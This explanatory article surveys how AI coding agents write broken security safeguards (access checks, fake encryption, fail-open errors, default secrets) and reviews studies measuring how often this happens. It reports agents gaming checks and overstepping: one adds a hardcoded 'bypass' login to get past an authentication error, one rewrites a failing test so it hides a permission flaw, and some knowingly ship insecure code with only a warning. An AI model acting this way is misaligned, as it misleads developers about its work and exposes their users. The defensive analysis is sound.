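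A feature test would pass, because the north manager can cancel north appointments. The most natural exploit test would pass too. A tester would probably log in as the north manager and request `/branches/south/appointments/7`, which the server refuses. The flaw appears only when the tester combines a branch the manager controls with an appointment from elsewhere. Adding the branch to the deletion fixes it:

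```js
await db.appointments.delete({
  id: req.params.id,
  branchId: req.params.branchId
})
```

*Suspected Until Inspected* lists checks on the wrong object and checks that trust a client-supplied identity among the ways authorization fails. A check can also test the wrong field, as in the XWiki patch that looked for a property XWiki does not have. Both people and language models can mistake code like this for a working safeguard. When the researchers asked a model to find authorization flaws in a deletion endpoint that had one, it reported none. When they asked whether the code restricted the deletion, the model cited a condition in the code as the restriction.

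Whether a missing ownership check is a flaw depends on the intended access policy, and Lovable has faced a dispute over this on its own platform. In April 2026 a researcher reported that anyone with a free account could read other users' source code, login credentials and chat histories, according to Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach*. Lovable first said there had been no breach, because the settings for public projects made this information visible. Lovable also said that HackerOne, a service through which researchers report flaws, had not escalated an earlier report for much the same reason.

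Lovable later accepted that users had understandably thought "public" meant only the published application was visible, and it closed off public access to the chats. Techzine does not say whether a model wrote the code involved. The server could have followed Lovable's policy exactly and still have violated the policy users thought they had agreed to.

### Encryption that anyone can reverse

Ownership checks usually fail because the rule is wrong. In other cases, the rule is right but the mechanism cannot enforce it. In the study by Deng and colleagues, the function `securelyStoreTokens` stored OAuth tokens, which let an application act on a user's account with another service. Nobody else should have been able to read the tokens, but the function's `encrypt` step only applied Base64 encoding.

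Base64 exists to carry data through systems that accept only ordinary text. It takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 characters from a published table. No step uses a secret key, and browsers include a function that reverses the process:

```js
btoa('secret')      // 'c2VjcmV0'
atob('c2VjcmV0')    // 'secret'
```

The application kept the result in `localStorage`, which any script running on its pages can read. An attacker who gets a script onto a page, for example through a comment that the site displays without sanitizing it, can copy the tokens and decode them with one line of code. They can then use the victim's account with the other service until the tokens expire or someone revokes them. This attack takes more work than exploiting the reversed guard, because the attacker first needs a way to run a script or read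 the victim's browser data.

Replacing Base64 with strong encryption would help less than it seems, because the page needs the key to use the tokens, and a malicious script on the same page can usually call the same decryption function. A safer design keeps the tokens on the server and gives the browser a session cookie marked `HttpOnly`, which scripts cannot read. An injected script could still send requests as the user while the page was open, but it could not steal the tokens.

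The Caesar cipher in the same study came from the user, who asked for it in the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. The agent encoded the project's OpenAI API key by moving each letter one or two places along the alphabet, depending on its position, and explained the rule in a comment above the key.

The opening characters that Deng and colleagues print are enough to check the rule by hand, counting positions from zero:

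```
in the file    u  l  -  q  t  p  l  -
shift back     2  1     1  2  1  2
original       s  k  -  p  r  o  j  -
```

OpenAI's project keys begin with `sk-proj-`, so the decoding is right. Even without the comment, an attacker who knew that prefix could compare it with the disguised version, work out the shifts and decode the rest of the key. They could then run up charges on the owner's OpenAI account. The disguise may make matters worse, because tools that search public code for leaked keys often look for that prefix and could miss the disguised key.

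A better cipher would not fix this plan either. The program has to decrypt the API key before it can call OpenAI, so it needs the decryption key. If the decryption key is in the public code, anyone can use it, and if the owner has somewhere private to keep it, they could keep the API key there instead. The usual solution is to put the API key in the server's private settings. An owner who has already published an API key must also revoke it, because deleting it from the current file leaves it in the older versions kept by Git, the system that records changes to the project's code.

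Neither failure affects normal use. A developer might test `encrypt` by checking that the output differs from the input and that decrypting it returns the original. Base64, the Caesar cipher and real encryption would all pass both checks. A useful exploit test would be to try to recover the secret from the stored text and the public code, without a key.

Deng and colleagues found only nine vulnerabilities that came from insecure instructions like this one, and rated all nine critical or high severity. The true number is probably larger, because they could identify these cases only when the instruction survived in the project's files or comments. An instruction typed into a chat would not have appeared there.

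### Login tokens written by hand

Safeguards that mostly work are the hardest to judge. *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, April 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex built the same web application from prompts that left most security choices open but required JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a standard form of login token. Claude Code used an existing JWT library in all six of its sessions, but Codex wrote its own token code in two of its six, once in Python and once for Node.js.

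A JWT has three parts, separated by dots. The header names the algorithm that signed the token, and the payload identifies the user and usually gives an expiry time. Both are encoded in a variant of Base64, which is acceptable here because the token does not need to hide them. The third part is the signature, which the server computes from the header, the payload and a secret, in this case using HMAC-SHA256. If patient B changes the payload to identify herself as A, the old signature no longer matches, and she cannot compute a new one without the secret.

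Ong and Vikati describe the Python code without printing it. A minimal version with the two weaknesses they identify would be:

```python
def read_token(token):
    header, payload, signature = token.split('.')
    expected = sign(header + '.' + payload)   # HMAC-SHA256
    if signature == expected:
        return decode(payload)
    raise InvalidToken()
```

One weakness is that the code compares signatures with `==`, which can stop at the first character that differs. A forged signature with a correct first character may therefore take very slightly longer to reject. An attacker who could measure this perfectly could find the signature one character at a time. The signature has 43 characters, each with at most 64 possible values, so this would take at most 43 × 64 = 2,752 guesses. Without the timing information, the attacker would have to guess among 2^256 possible signatures.

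The timing differences are tiny compared with the variation in network delays, so an attacker would have to repeat each guess many times and average the results. Ong and Vikati call the code vulnerable in theory and the attack difficult over a network, and they did not test for it. A simple fix is to use Python's `hmac.compare_digest`, which is designed to compare secrets without leaking this information. Codex's Node.js version used the equivalent function, `timingSafeEqual`.

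The code also never validates the algorithm named in the header. The JWT standard allows the value `none`, for tokens without a signature. If a server uses whatever algorithm the header names, B can write `none`, leave the signature empty and log in as anyone. This would be as easy to exploit as the reversed guard.

Ong and Vikati say that the Python code does not defend against this attack, but they describe the code as computing HMAC-SHA256 over the header and payload. If it does this for every token, as the version above does, a token marked `none` still fails because its empty signature doesn't match the expected one. The code could become vulnerable if someone later added a second algorithm and used the header to choose between them. Rejecting any header that doesn't name HMAC-SHA256 would make that mistake harder to introduce.

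Both problems are therefore less urgent than a missing ownership check. Ong and Vikati worry more about the decision to write token code at all, because someone then has to review and maintain it. They consider Codex's password hashing sound, although Codex also built that from standard functions while Claude Code installed the popular package bcrypt.

Their exploit tests gave the session with the handwritten Python code the same score as Codex's other two Python sessions, which used the library PyJWT. With PyJWT, the equivalent check is one line, in which the programmer fixes the permitted algorithm:

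```python
jwt.decode(token, SECRET, algorithms=['HS256'])
```

`HS256` is the standard's name for HMAC-SHA256. The library rejects any token whose header specifies a different algorithm, and it compares the signatures without the timing leak.

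## Safeguards that give way on errors, missing settings and unfinished work

The one-line PyJWT check works only if `SECRET` holds a value that outsiders don't know. Many other checks also depend on something external, such as a private setting, a service that responds or a password column in the database. If it is missing, the check can't produce a valid result, and the program has to allow or refuse the request without one. Developers seldom see which it does, because their own machines usually have everything the check needs.

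### Errors that turn into permission

Suppose the clinic keeps its rules about who may see whose records in a separate permission service. An agent writes a function that asks the service, and a route that calls the function:

```js
async function mayRead(user, appointment) {
  try {
    return await permissions.check(user.id, appointment.id)
  } catch (err) {
    log(err)
    return true                     // fails open
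  }
}

app.get('/appointments/:id', requireAuth, async (req, res) => {
  const appointment = await db.appointments.findById(req.params.id)
  try {
    if (!await mayRead(req.user, appointment)) return res.sendStatus(403)
  } catch (err) {
    return res.sendStatus(503)      // fails closed, but never runs
  }
  res.json(appointment)
})
```

`mayRead` catches errors from the permission service and returns `true`, so during an outage any logged-in patient can read any appointment. Someone who read only the route would approve it, because the route replies "service unavailable" and sends no data if `mayRead` throws an error. But `mayRead` doesn't pass the service's errors on to the route, so the page keeps working and the only sign of trouble is a line in the log. An attacker who could overload the permission service could cause the outage on purpose.

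*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. An optional component asks a language model to check a proposed tool call against a security policy and answer allow, deny or ask the user. The component returns "allow" if the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails. If a tool has no policy, the model checks the call against an empty one. Five of the component's six return paths allow the call. Two later guards would block the call if they received an error, but the component has already turned every error into an ordinary approval. The paper studies programs that call language models, regardless of who or what wrote the code, so it shows how fail-open handling defeats later checks but not how often models write such handling.

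The clinic's repair is to delete code:

```js
async function mayRead(user, appointment) {
  return await permissions.check(user.id, appointment.id)
}
```

The error now reaches the route, which refuses the request, so nobody can read an appointment while the permission service is down. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. The clinic could reduce this downtime by retrying failed requests or running a second copy of the service. Reusing the service's last answer would also keep the page up, but that answer may be out of date. To test the repair, a developer can replace the permission service with a function that always throws and request A's appointment as B.

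The best evidence on whether models write more of this code than people do comes from *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which compared 955 files that coding agents had contributed to public projects with 955 human-written files of similar length in the same languages. Its scanner, which looks for code that hides its own failures, found 263 problems with exception handling in the agents' files and 185 in the human ones. It found about as many scattered fallbacks, where code substitutes a weaker result when the proper one is unavailable, in the agents' files (33) as in the human ones (35).

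These figures support the claim that agents swallow more errors, but not that they write more silent fallbacks. They are also limited evidence about safeguards. The scanner uses Parris's own rules and does not check for security vulnerabilities, and a swallowed error may be harmless or even intended, such as when a page leaves out a weather widget that failed to load. An earlier comparison of 600 files found the same difference in exception handling, although agents and people had about the same overall rate of serious findings in Python.

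MITRE's *Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions* describes the category of that name, one of ten in OWASP's 2025 list of web application risks. Deng and colleagues put only 41 of their 1,186 vulnerabilities in this category and rated none of them critical. The count may miss some serious cases, because they assigned each vulnerability to a single category. For example, the application that kept storing secrets after calling a nonexistent encryption function had both an encryption failure and an error-handling failure.

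### Missing settings with a built-in substitute

Programs usually get their secrets from environment variables, which are settings that the machine supplies when it starts the program. A developer who downloads a project may not have set them yet, so a common convenience is to supply a substitute:

```js
const secret = process.env.JWT_SECRET || 'supersecretkey'
```

The `||` selects the value on its right if the one on its left is missing or empty. This is harmless on a laptop, but if the clinic's live server lacks the setting, or somebody has mistyped its name as `JWT_SECERT`, the application will start normally and sign every login token with a phrase that is in its source code. Patients can log in and out as usual, because the server signs and verifies tokens with the same value. B can write a token that identifies her as A, sign it with `supersecretkey`, and send it to the server. The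 signature will be valid, so even carefully written token-checking code will accept it.

An attacker may not even need the source code to guess a signing key, because she can try a short list of phrases that models favour. The security vendor Invicti analysed about 20,000 web applications generated by language models and found `supersecretkey` in 1,182 of them, or about 6%. Several different models had used it. Invicti counted the phrase wherever it appeared, so some of those applications may never have used it to sign anything.

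The fail-closed version stops the application from starting:

```js
const secret = process.env.JWT_SECRET
if (!secret) throw new Error('JWT_SECRET is not set')
```

One forgotten setting now takes down the whole site, including pages that need no login. However, this happens when somebody starts the program and is probably watching, whereas a permission service can fail when nobody is. To spare developers the set-up, the program could instead generate a random secret each time it starts. Nobody could guess the secret, but every restart would log all the patients out, and two servers sharing the work would reject each other's tokens.

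The start-up check can miss secrets built into configuration files. Invicti found such secrets in files like `.env` and `docker-compose.yml`, which supply the environment variables. If an agent writes `JWT_SECRET=supersecretkey` in one of these files, the setting exists and the check passes. To prevent this, the program would also have to reject known phrases, or the owner would have to replace the value before release.

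*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (Rashidi, 2026) compares 411 code samples from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 117 answers written by people on Stack Overflow. Text patterns detected hard-coded secrets in 36% of the model samples examined for them and hard-coded secret keys in 50%, but detected neither in the human answers. However, the human sample is small and has no answers for several tasks, and a short answer that never sets up a secret cannot hard-code one.

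Rashidi's results also show that the models can produce the safe alternative. Among the samples examined for this practice, every model sample read the secret from the environment or a secure store, and no human answer did. These samples probably came from a task that asked specifically how to load an API key. If so, models may handle a secret properly when the request is about the secret, but write a placeholder into the code when the secret is a detail of another task, such as building a login page.

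A missing entry in a table can do the same damage as a missing secret. *The Memory Trap* (2026), a paper on how agents misapply lessons from earlier tasks, uses a permission check built around this line of Python:

```python
return perm in PERMS.get(role, PERMS['admin'])
```

`PERMS` lists what each role may do, and the second argument of `get` is what Python returns when a role isn't listed. Here that default is `PERMS['admin']`, so any unknown role gets an administrator's permissions. The researchers created this flaw deliberately, but it would be easy to introduce by accident. If the clinic hired its first receptionist and nobody added the role to `PERMS`, the receptionist could delete patients' records. With an empty set as the default, the receptionist could do nothing until somebody added the role, and would presumably report the problem on the first day.

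### Applications that are public until someone changes a setting

A platform that publishes applications also has to decide who can open an application when its owner hasn't chosen a setting. In May 2026 the Israeli security firm RedAccess reported on applications built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Some of these tools made applications public unless users changed the setting, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Search engines had indexed many of the applications, so strangers could find them without knowing the address.

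Reports disagree about what the figure of 5,000 counts. Axios reports 380,000 publicly accessible assets, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Futurism, summarizing an article in Wired, reports 5,000 applications with "virtually no security or authentication of any kind" and says that 40% exposed sensitive data. There is strong evidence that some of the leaks were real. Axios itself opened several of the applications and found a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and unredacted customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier. RedAccess also described summaries of conversations between a hospital's doctors and patients.

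Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that users choose whether their applications are public and can change the setting with one click, and that "public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior." Wix, which owns Base44, said that the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public. It also complained that RedAccess had withheld the addresses it needed to examine them. Lovable said it had received no addresses or technical details either, and told Wired that creators are ultimately responsible for configuring their applications. Netlify did not respond to either outlet.

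These replies are fair to owners who selected "public", and Wix may be right about its two cases, but owners who never opened the settings didn't knowingly make that choice. Neither Axios nor Futurism reports how many of the exposed applications were still on the original setting, so the findings don't show how much of the exposure the defaults caused.

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults applies here almost unchanged. The first visitor will complain if a website meant to be public is private, but nobody will complain if a tool meant only for staff is public, because the staff can use it either way. Dor Zvi, RedAccess's chief executive, said that his mother builds applications with Lovable and that he doubts she will think about role-based access.

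There is also an argument for the platforms' public defaults. By Axios's figures, only about 1.3% of the public assets contained sensitive corporate data. Most of the other owners may have wanted their work to be public, and a private default would have added a step for them. A platform could avoid guessing by asking owners to choose public or private when they publish, with neither option preselected.

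### Logins that nobody finished

Temporary code is normal in software development, and so is forgetting about it. The sign-in route that Deng and colleagues found, which logged people in by email address alone, worked roughly like this:

```js
app.post('/signin', async (req, res) => {
  const { email, password } = req.body
  const user = await users.findByEmail(email)
  // TODO: check the password once the table has a column for it
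  req.login(user, err => res.sendStatus(err ? 500 : 204))
})
```

The second line reads the password sent by the browser, but the code never checks it. Anyone who knows a user's email address can log in as that user with any password. The developer would have typed the right password, seen the right page, and had no reason to suspect a problem. Logging in once with a wrong password would have exposed the flaw.

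The agent had a real obstacle, and it recorded the remaining work clearly and in the right place. But an agent works from its instructions, the files it has read and the recent conversation, and a note in one file can drop out of that context as the project grows. Nothing else in the process made anyone return to the note before release. Deng and colleagues attribute 50 of the vulnerabilities in their study to deferred tasks of this kind.

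A route that fails closed would reply "not implemented" until the check exists. This would hold up development, because nobody could see the pages behind the login. A common compromise is to allow the shortcut only during development, but the condition needs care:

```js
if (process.env.NODE_ENV !== 'production') allowShortcut()   // fails open
if (process.env.DEV_LOGIN === 'yes') allowShortcut()         // fails closed
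```

Node.js programs conventionally use the `NODE_ENV` setting to distinguish a live server from a developer's machine. If nobody sets it on the live server, the first line allows the shortcut there. The second line allows the shortcut only where somebody has turned it on, which means one more thing to set up on each developer's machine.

When the password comparison is added to the login after release, existing users have no stored password to compare with, so each will have to set one, for example through a link sent to their email address. The owner should also end all current sessions, since some may belong to intruders.

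### Bugs that an agent fixes by removing the check

In another application from the same study, logging in through Supabase produced an authentication error. An agent got round it by adding a separate "bypass" login with a fixed username and password written into the code. A minimal version would be:

```js
// Supabase login returns an error, so use this for now
app.post('/bypass-login', (req, res) => {
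  const { email, password } = req.body
  if (email === 'demo@clinic.example' && password === 'demo123') {
    return res.json({ token: signToken(demoUser) })
  }
  res.sendStatus(401)
})
```

The change succeeds as debugging, since the developer can now log in and the error message has gone. But the new route also accepts the same credentials from everyone else. The study covered only applications with public source code, so anyone who found the repository could read those credentials. In policy terms, the agent replaced an over-restriction that the developer noticed immediately with an under-restriction that causes no trouble in normal use.

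The bypass also leaves the original error unexplained. Supabase might have been rejecting the login for a good reason, such as an unconfirmed email address. In that case, the safeguard was working, and the agent treated a correct rejection as a bug. If a wrong setting caused the error, the bypass did not fix it.

Ordinary exploit tests might miss the new route, because the bypass login correctly rejects a wrong password and the original login may still keep intruders out. The tester has to find the fixed credentials in the code and try them. Changing the password on the Supabase account would not close the route, because the route never checks Supabase. The owner has to delete the route, cancel any tokens it has issued and then find out why the original login failed.

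Deng and colleagues attribute 100 vulnerabilities to fixes with side effects like this. Their other examples include relaxing a server's rules about which websites may send it requests from a visitor's browser. When a developer's own page breaks one of these rules, the browser blocks the request and reports an error. Accepting requests from every website removes the error, but a narrower fix is to add only the address of the developer's page to the list of allowed sites.

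An agent can also hide an error by changing the test that detects it. *The Memory Trap* examined this with the permission check that treats unknown roles as administrators. The file's documentation said that an unknown role should be denied everything, and a test correctly failed because a role called `ghost` could delete things. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, could edit the test but not the file with the flaw.

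In two runs without memory of earlier work, the agent left the test alone and reported the flaw. In two other runs, it had a note from ten earlier repairs in which the tests had been out of date, with advice to correct the test and leave the code as it was. Both times, the agent rewrote the test to expect `ghost` to have permission to delete. The test then passed, which hid the flaw, although the agent mentioned in its reply that the code contained "a real security-shaped bug". Four runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a test can pass because it was written to match what the code does rather than what it should do.

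### Spending limits, confirmations and audits

Safeguards that have nothing to do with access rely on the same settings and lookups. Suppose the clinic's staff can order supplies up to a daily limit, and an agent writes:

```js
const limit = Number(process.env.DAILY_LIMIT)
if (spentToday + price > limit) return refuse()
placeOrder()
```

If nobody has set `DAILY_LIMIT`, `Number` returns the special value `NaN`, "not a number". JavaScript evaluates every greater-than comparison with `NaN` as false, so the second line never refuses and staff can spend without limit. Stating the condition for permission instead of the condition for refusal fixes this:

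```js
if (spentToday + price <= limit) return placeOrder()
refuse()
```

The comparison is still false when the limit is missing, but now the application refuses every order, so someone is likely to notice. An age check written as `if (age < 18) return refuse()` also lets through a user whose age is undefined. If a deletion route reads the user's confirmation with `req.body.confirmed ?? true`, it treats a request that leaves out the confirmation as confirmed.

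Audit records are safeguards too, since they let an organization find out afterwards what its software did. Parris reports that, while he was building software to govern AI systems, coding agents repeatedly added silent exception handlers to the code that wrote these records. With such a handler, if the write fails, the action goes ahead and leaves no trace. Fail-closed code would block the action until the record could be written, so a full disk could stop the whole system. Blocking may be right for a bank transfer but excessive for a change of profile picture. Parris's report is a developer's recollection and gives no count of these handlers.

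*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a failure in the audit of a system that runs language-model agents, though it does not attribute the faulty code to a model. The audit ran a series of checks and printed a summary that counted only those with the status `fail`. Checks that crashed had the status `error`, so the audit reported that everything was in order when some checks had not finished. Counting every status other than a pass would have prevented this.

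It would not have prevented the second failure. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had theirs in a field with a different name. For each of these, the program found nothing, ran empty code without an error and recorded a pass. This went unnoticed for months, until a test of a newly added check deliberately broke what the check was meant to protect, and the check still passed.

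## How often models write such safeguards, and why

Most of the failures described so far are single cases, and people tend to publish the striking ones. To estimate a rate, somebody has to choose applications without knowing which are flawed and then examine all of them. Deng and colleagues did this for open-source applications built with the popular tools Claude Code and Lovable.

### An audit of 200 live applications

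They searched GitHub for traces that the two tools leave in a project, such as a folder named `.claude`. After excluding trivial projects, very large ones and any with a substantial human contribution, they had 9,041 applications. All but 346 were web applications. They randomly selected 200 of the 984 web applications that were live.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability that two authors independently judged exploitable. There were 1,186 such vulnerabilities in total, with a median of six per affected application. Of these, 219 were rated critical and 561 high, together about two-thirds of the total.

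With a sample of 200 applications, the 91.0% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The choice of applications matters more, because all of them had public source code and private business software may get more or less review. The traces also show which tool was used but not which model, so the figure reflects whatever models Claude Code and Lovable were running when people built these projects.

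Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 vulnerabilities (28.58%) in 64% of the applications. For the safeguards discussed here, 64% is probably a better guide than the overall 91.0%, which also includes problems such as poor security logs and secret files published with the code. Injection flaws, where the program passes unchecked input to a database or a web page, affected 54% of the applications, and authentication failures affected 51.5%.

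None of these figures separates missing safeguards from defective ones. Deng and colleagues attribute broken access control to "missing or incomplete authorization checks" and count both together.

Larger applications had more vulnerabilities, but fewer per line of code. The average rose from about two in applications with up to 5,000 lines to about 12 in those with more than 20,000, while the rate per thousand lines fell from 0.85 to 0.22. Larger projects may contain more code unrelated to security, or the audit may have missed more of their vulnerabilities.

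### Eight failure modes

To find out how the vulnerabilities arose, two researchers separately read the flawed code, the comments around it and the commits that introduced it, and each wrote a short description of what had gone wrong. They merged their descriptions into eight failure modes and grouped these into three classes, which they call memory, objective and knowledge defects.

| Class | Failure mode | What went wrong | Count | Critical or high |
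|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (160) | Incomplete change propagation | The agent protected one place but not others | 110 | 66% |
| | Forgotten obligations | Code marked as temporary reached users | 50 | 90% |
| Objective (274) | Demo-oriented design | The design put a quick demonstration before security | 174 | 79% |
| | Function-fix side effects | A bug fix weakened or bypassed a protection | 100 | 77% |
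| Knowledge (752) | Hidden security rules | The code broke a rule that the user hadn't stated | 658 | 58% |
| | User-dependent security | The agent left a security step to the user | 72 | 67% |
| | Hallucination | The code relied on something that doesn't exist | 13 | 62% |
| | Insecure instructions | The agent followed an unsafe instruction | 9 | 100% |

(Deng and colleagues give no severity for hallucination. Subtracting the other seven modes from the study's totals leaves 8 critical or high vulnerabilities out of 13.)

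Hidden security rules account for more than half of the total. Besides server-side enforcement, they include hashing passwords before storing them and checking input before using it in a database query. User-dependent security is similar, except that the agent relies on somebody else to do the work. In one case, an agent wrote code that saved database backups among the project's files, and the owner then published them on GitHub, including users' email addresses and hashed passwords.

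The two authors' descriptions agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But this only shows that two people drew the same conclusion from the same evidence, and that evidence doesn't show how the agent worked. For example, one agent required an API key on its new routes but left 11 old ones open, which the study calls a memory defect. The agent may have forgotten the old routes, but it may also never have opened the file that contains them, or it may have read the request as applying only to the new ones. All three would produce the same code and commit.

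The largest category is the least certain, because calling a rule hidden requires knowing what the user asked for, and the project's files seldom show that. Some users may have asked for a permission check and not received one. Flaws without a revealing comment or commit probably also tend to land in this category, because the other modes need more specific evidence. The counts therefore describe the flawed code reasonably well, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the flaws.

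### Giving agents the same tasks again

An experiment in the same study gives better evidence about causes. Deng and colleagues chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, covering every failure mode except hallucination, which they found too hard to reproduce. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent to build the same feature, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar vulnerability appeared.

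The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models from 2026, and a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing from the baseline. With three attempts per set-up, this made 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs.

| Set-up | Vulnerability returned (of 210 runs) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: GPT-5.6 Terra, short prompt | 54 | 25.7% |
| Prompt adds "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
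| Agent has a set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 96 | 45.7% |

The 25.7% is how often GPT-5.6 Terra repeated a mistake that another agent had already made on the same task. It excludes new mistakes, so it is not the rate at which the model writes vulnerable code.

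Saying that the code should be ready for production and giving the agent a reusable set of security instructions each more than halved the baseline rate. Asking for tidy code or for a self-review changed the outcome in six runs at most, which could easily be chance. The stronger Sol did worse than Terra by one run. In 22% of the combinations of task and set-up, three identical attempts didn't all have the same result, so one safe result is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

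The detailed technical prompt did worst, which is surprising because careful specification is standard advice. Deng and colleagues conclude from the agents' logs that the agents followed the technical instructions literally and used less of their own judgement about security. If so, the effect of adding detail depends on what the detail covers. A prompt that specified who may read each record might well have helped, but the experiment deliberately left the security rule at stake out of every prompt.

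The name "knowledge defects" doesn't fit these results well. Vulnerabilities from hidden security rules came back in 16 of 66 runs with the baseline prompt, and in 4 with "ready for production" added. A phrase that short can't teach a model to check permissions on the server, so GPT-5.6 Terra must already have learned most of the rules it had been breaking. Deng and colleagues say that agents may lack a security requirement or fail to bring it up. The experiment suggests that the second is more common, at least for this model. Rashidi's comparison with Stack Overflow suggested the same, because the models there seemed to handle secrets safely when the task was about secrets.

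"Memory defects" raises a similar doubt. Each replay was a single task, so the agent had little earlier conversation to forget. Yet the baseline agent repeated an incomplete change in 4 of 30 runs, so some of these flaws must have another cause, such as the agent not searching the project for other places that need the same protection. Forgotten obligations are harder to replay, because a single task can show whether an agent postpones a password check but not whether it would have returned to the check weeks later.

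Objective defects, in which the agent puts working features ahead of security, are a better explanation. Bug fixes with side effects had the highest baseline rate of any mode, at 13 of 27 runs. In these tasks, the quickest way to satisfy the user was to weaken a protection. The two most effective changes reduced the count to 7 of 27.

Deng and colleagues found more direct evidence in the logs of all 434 runs, across the three models, in which the vulnerability came back. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment in place of a fix. The true share may be higher, because an agent can produce a familiar unsafe pattern without mentioning it. Deng and colleagues recommend that an unresolved risk should stop the agent from finishing the task, rather than being left as a note to a user who may not understand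 it.

All of this evidence comes from the GPT-5.6 models, whereas Claude Code and Lovable built the original applications. The replays show that a different and fairly recent family of models makes many of the same mistakes, but the original agents may have made them for different reasons.

### Known prompts and known models

Two other studies had models write applications from scratch, so the researchers knew both the request and the model that answered it.

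In his Turku thesis, Khan had GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt each of the five server-building tasks five times, with no general security advice in the prompts. For each task, he picked the three servers with the fewest findings from automated tools and the three with the most. He attacked these 30 of the 75 servers by hand and found flaws in 22 (73%). Because of how he picked them, 73% isn't an estimate for all 75, but the attacks show that servers with few automated findings can be insecure.

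Several of the flaws were in safeguards that GPT-5.2 had included but could not enforce. One server was meant to accept only certain types of uploaded file, but it relied on the type the sender declared. The filter failed open when Khan uploaded a Windows program without declaring a type, and the server stored the file. A payment server checked whether a customer had already paid for an order, but it didn't lock the order while checking. Several simultaneous payment requests could all pass the check, and the server charged for the order more than once.

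DeepSeek V3.2 did poorly partly because it wrote more code. Its servers averaged 319 lines and Gemini's 197, because DeepSeek often added features that nobody had requested, such as administrative lists and transaction histories. Automated tests of the running servers produced 66 findings for DeepSeek and 43 for Gemini, or about 8 and 9 per thousand lines, so by this measure their code was about equally fragile. (More than half of the findings across all three models were crashes and other availability problems, rather than leaks.) Static scanners, however, found almost twice as many problems per line in DeepSeek's code. The total number of problems still matters to the owner, since every extra route needs its own permission check.

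Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model makes the same mistake each time it builds the same feature. They collected 1,050 programs from six models: Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok and Composer, which belongs to the coding tool Cursor. Two static scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, searched the programs for flaws. For each model, the researchers then built a table that links visible features, such as a login form or a checkout, to the flaws that tend to accompany them. Leaving out a small statistical correction for rare flaws, the score for each pair is:

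```
score = log( P(flaw | feature) / P(flaw) ) - log( 1 + 0.8 * U )
```

`P(flaw | feature)` is the flaw's share of the scanners' findings for that feature, and `P(flaw)` is its share across all features. `U` is the number of features for which the table already lists the flaw. The last term uses this count to stop a few very common flaws from filling every row. Suppose one flaw makes up 30% of the findings for logins and 10% of findings overall. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. If the table already lists the flaw for two other features, the penalty is log(2.6), or about 0.96, and the score drops to about 0.14.

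The researchers tested the tables on applications they had not used to build them. In 72.5% of these applications, a table correctly predicted at least one flaw that Semgrep had reported, using only the features a visitor could see. The same number of random guesses did so in 20.3%. With CodeQL, the figures were 69.4% and 10.1%. In the table for Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, a checkout page is linked to database injection and a missing rate limit. Predictions were nearly as good when the researchers built the table without any applications of the target's type, such as online shops.

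The six models seem to share most of their insecure habits, although Kordonsky and colleagues conclude that each model has its own. Their predictions support the existence of habits more clearly than differences between models. When the researchers used another model's table to make the predictions, coverage of the Semgrep findings fell by 16.4 percentage points but stayed at roughly three-quarters of its previous level. The models may have learned the same habits from the same public code, or some features may be prone to certain flaws whoever writes them. The study has no human-written applications that could settle this.

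It also provides little evidence about ownership checks, because the tables cover only flaws that the scanners can recognize, such as database injection and missing rate limits. When the researchers checked a sample of the findings by hand, they confirmed 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's.

### Comparisons with code written by people

People also forget to protect old routes and leave temporary logins in place. Blaming the models requires evidence that they make these mistakes more often, and Deng and colleagues have no matched sample of human-written applications. They found broken access control in 64% of vibe-coded applications and cite OWASP's rate of 3.74% for reference. They warn against comparing the figures directly, because the two data sets differ in scope and in how people looked for flaws. An equally intensive audit of OWASP's applications would presumably have found the flaw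 in more of them.

Vulnerability rates for files and for whole applications are also easy to misread when compared. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, examined 7,703 GitHub files that developers had credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, and found no identifiable vulnerability in 87.9% of them. This is consistent with finding flaws in 91.0% of applications, because an application contains many files. If each file independently had a 12.1% chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw in a 20-file application would be 1 − 0.879^20, or about 92%. The median application in Deng and colleagues' corpus had 100 files. Real flaws cluster, however, so this calculation exaggerates the risk.

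The most closely matched comparison of human and machine code uses single functions. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 human-written functions from open-source projects and had OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder write each one again from its docstring, the short description programmers put beside a function. Scanners found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the models' Python and Java than in the human versions. In C, the models' code had fewer high-severity problems than the human code.

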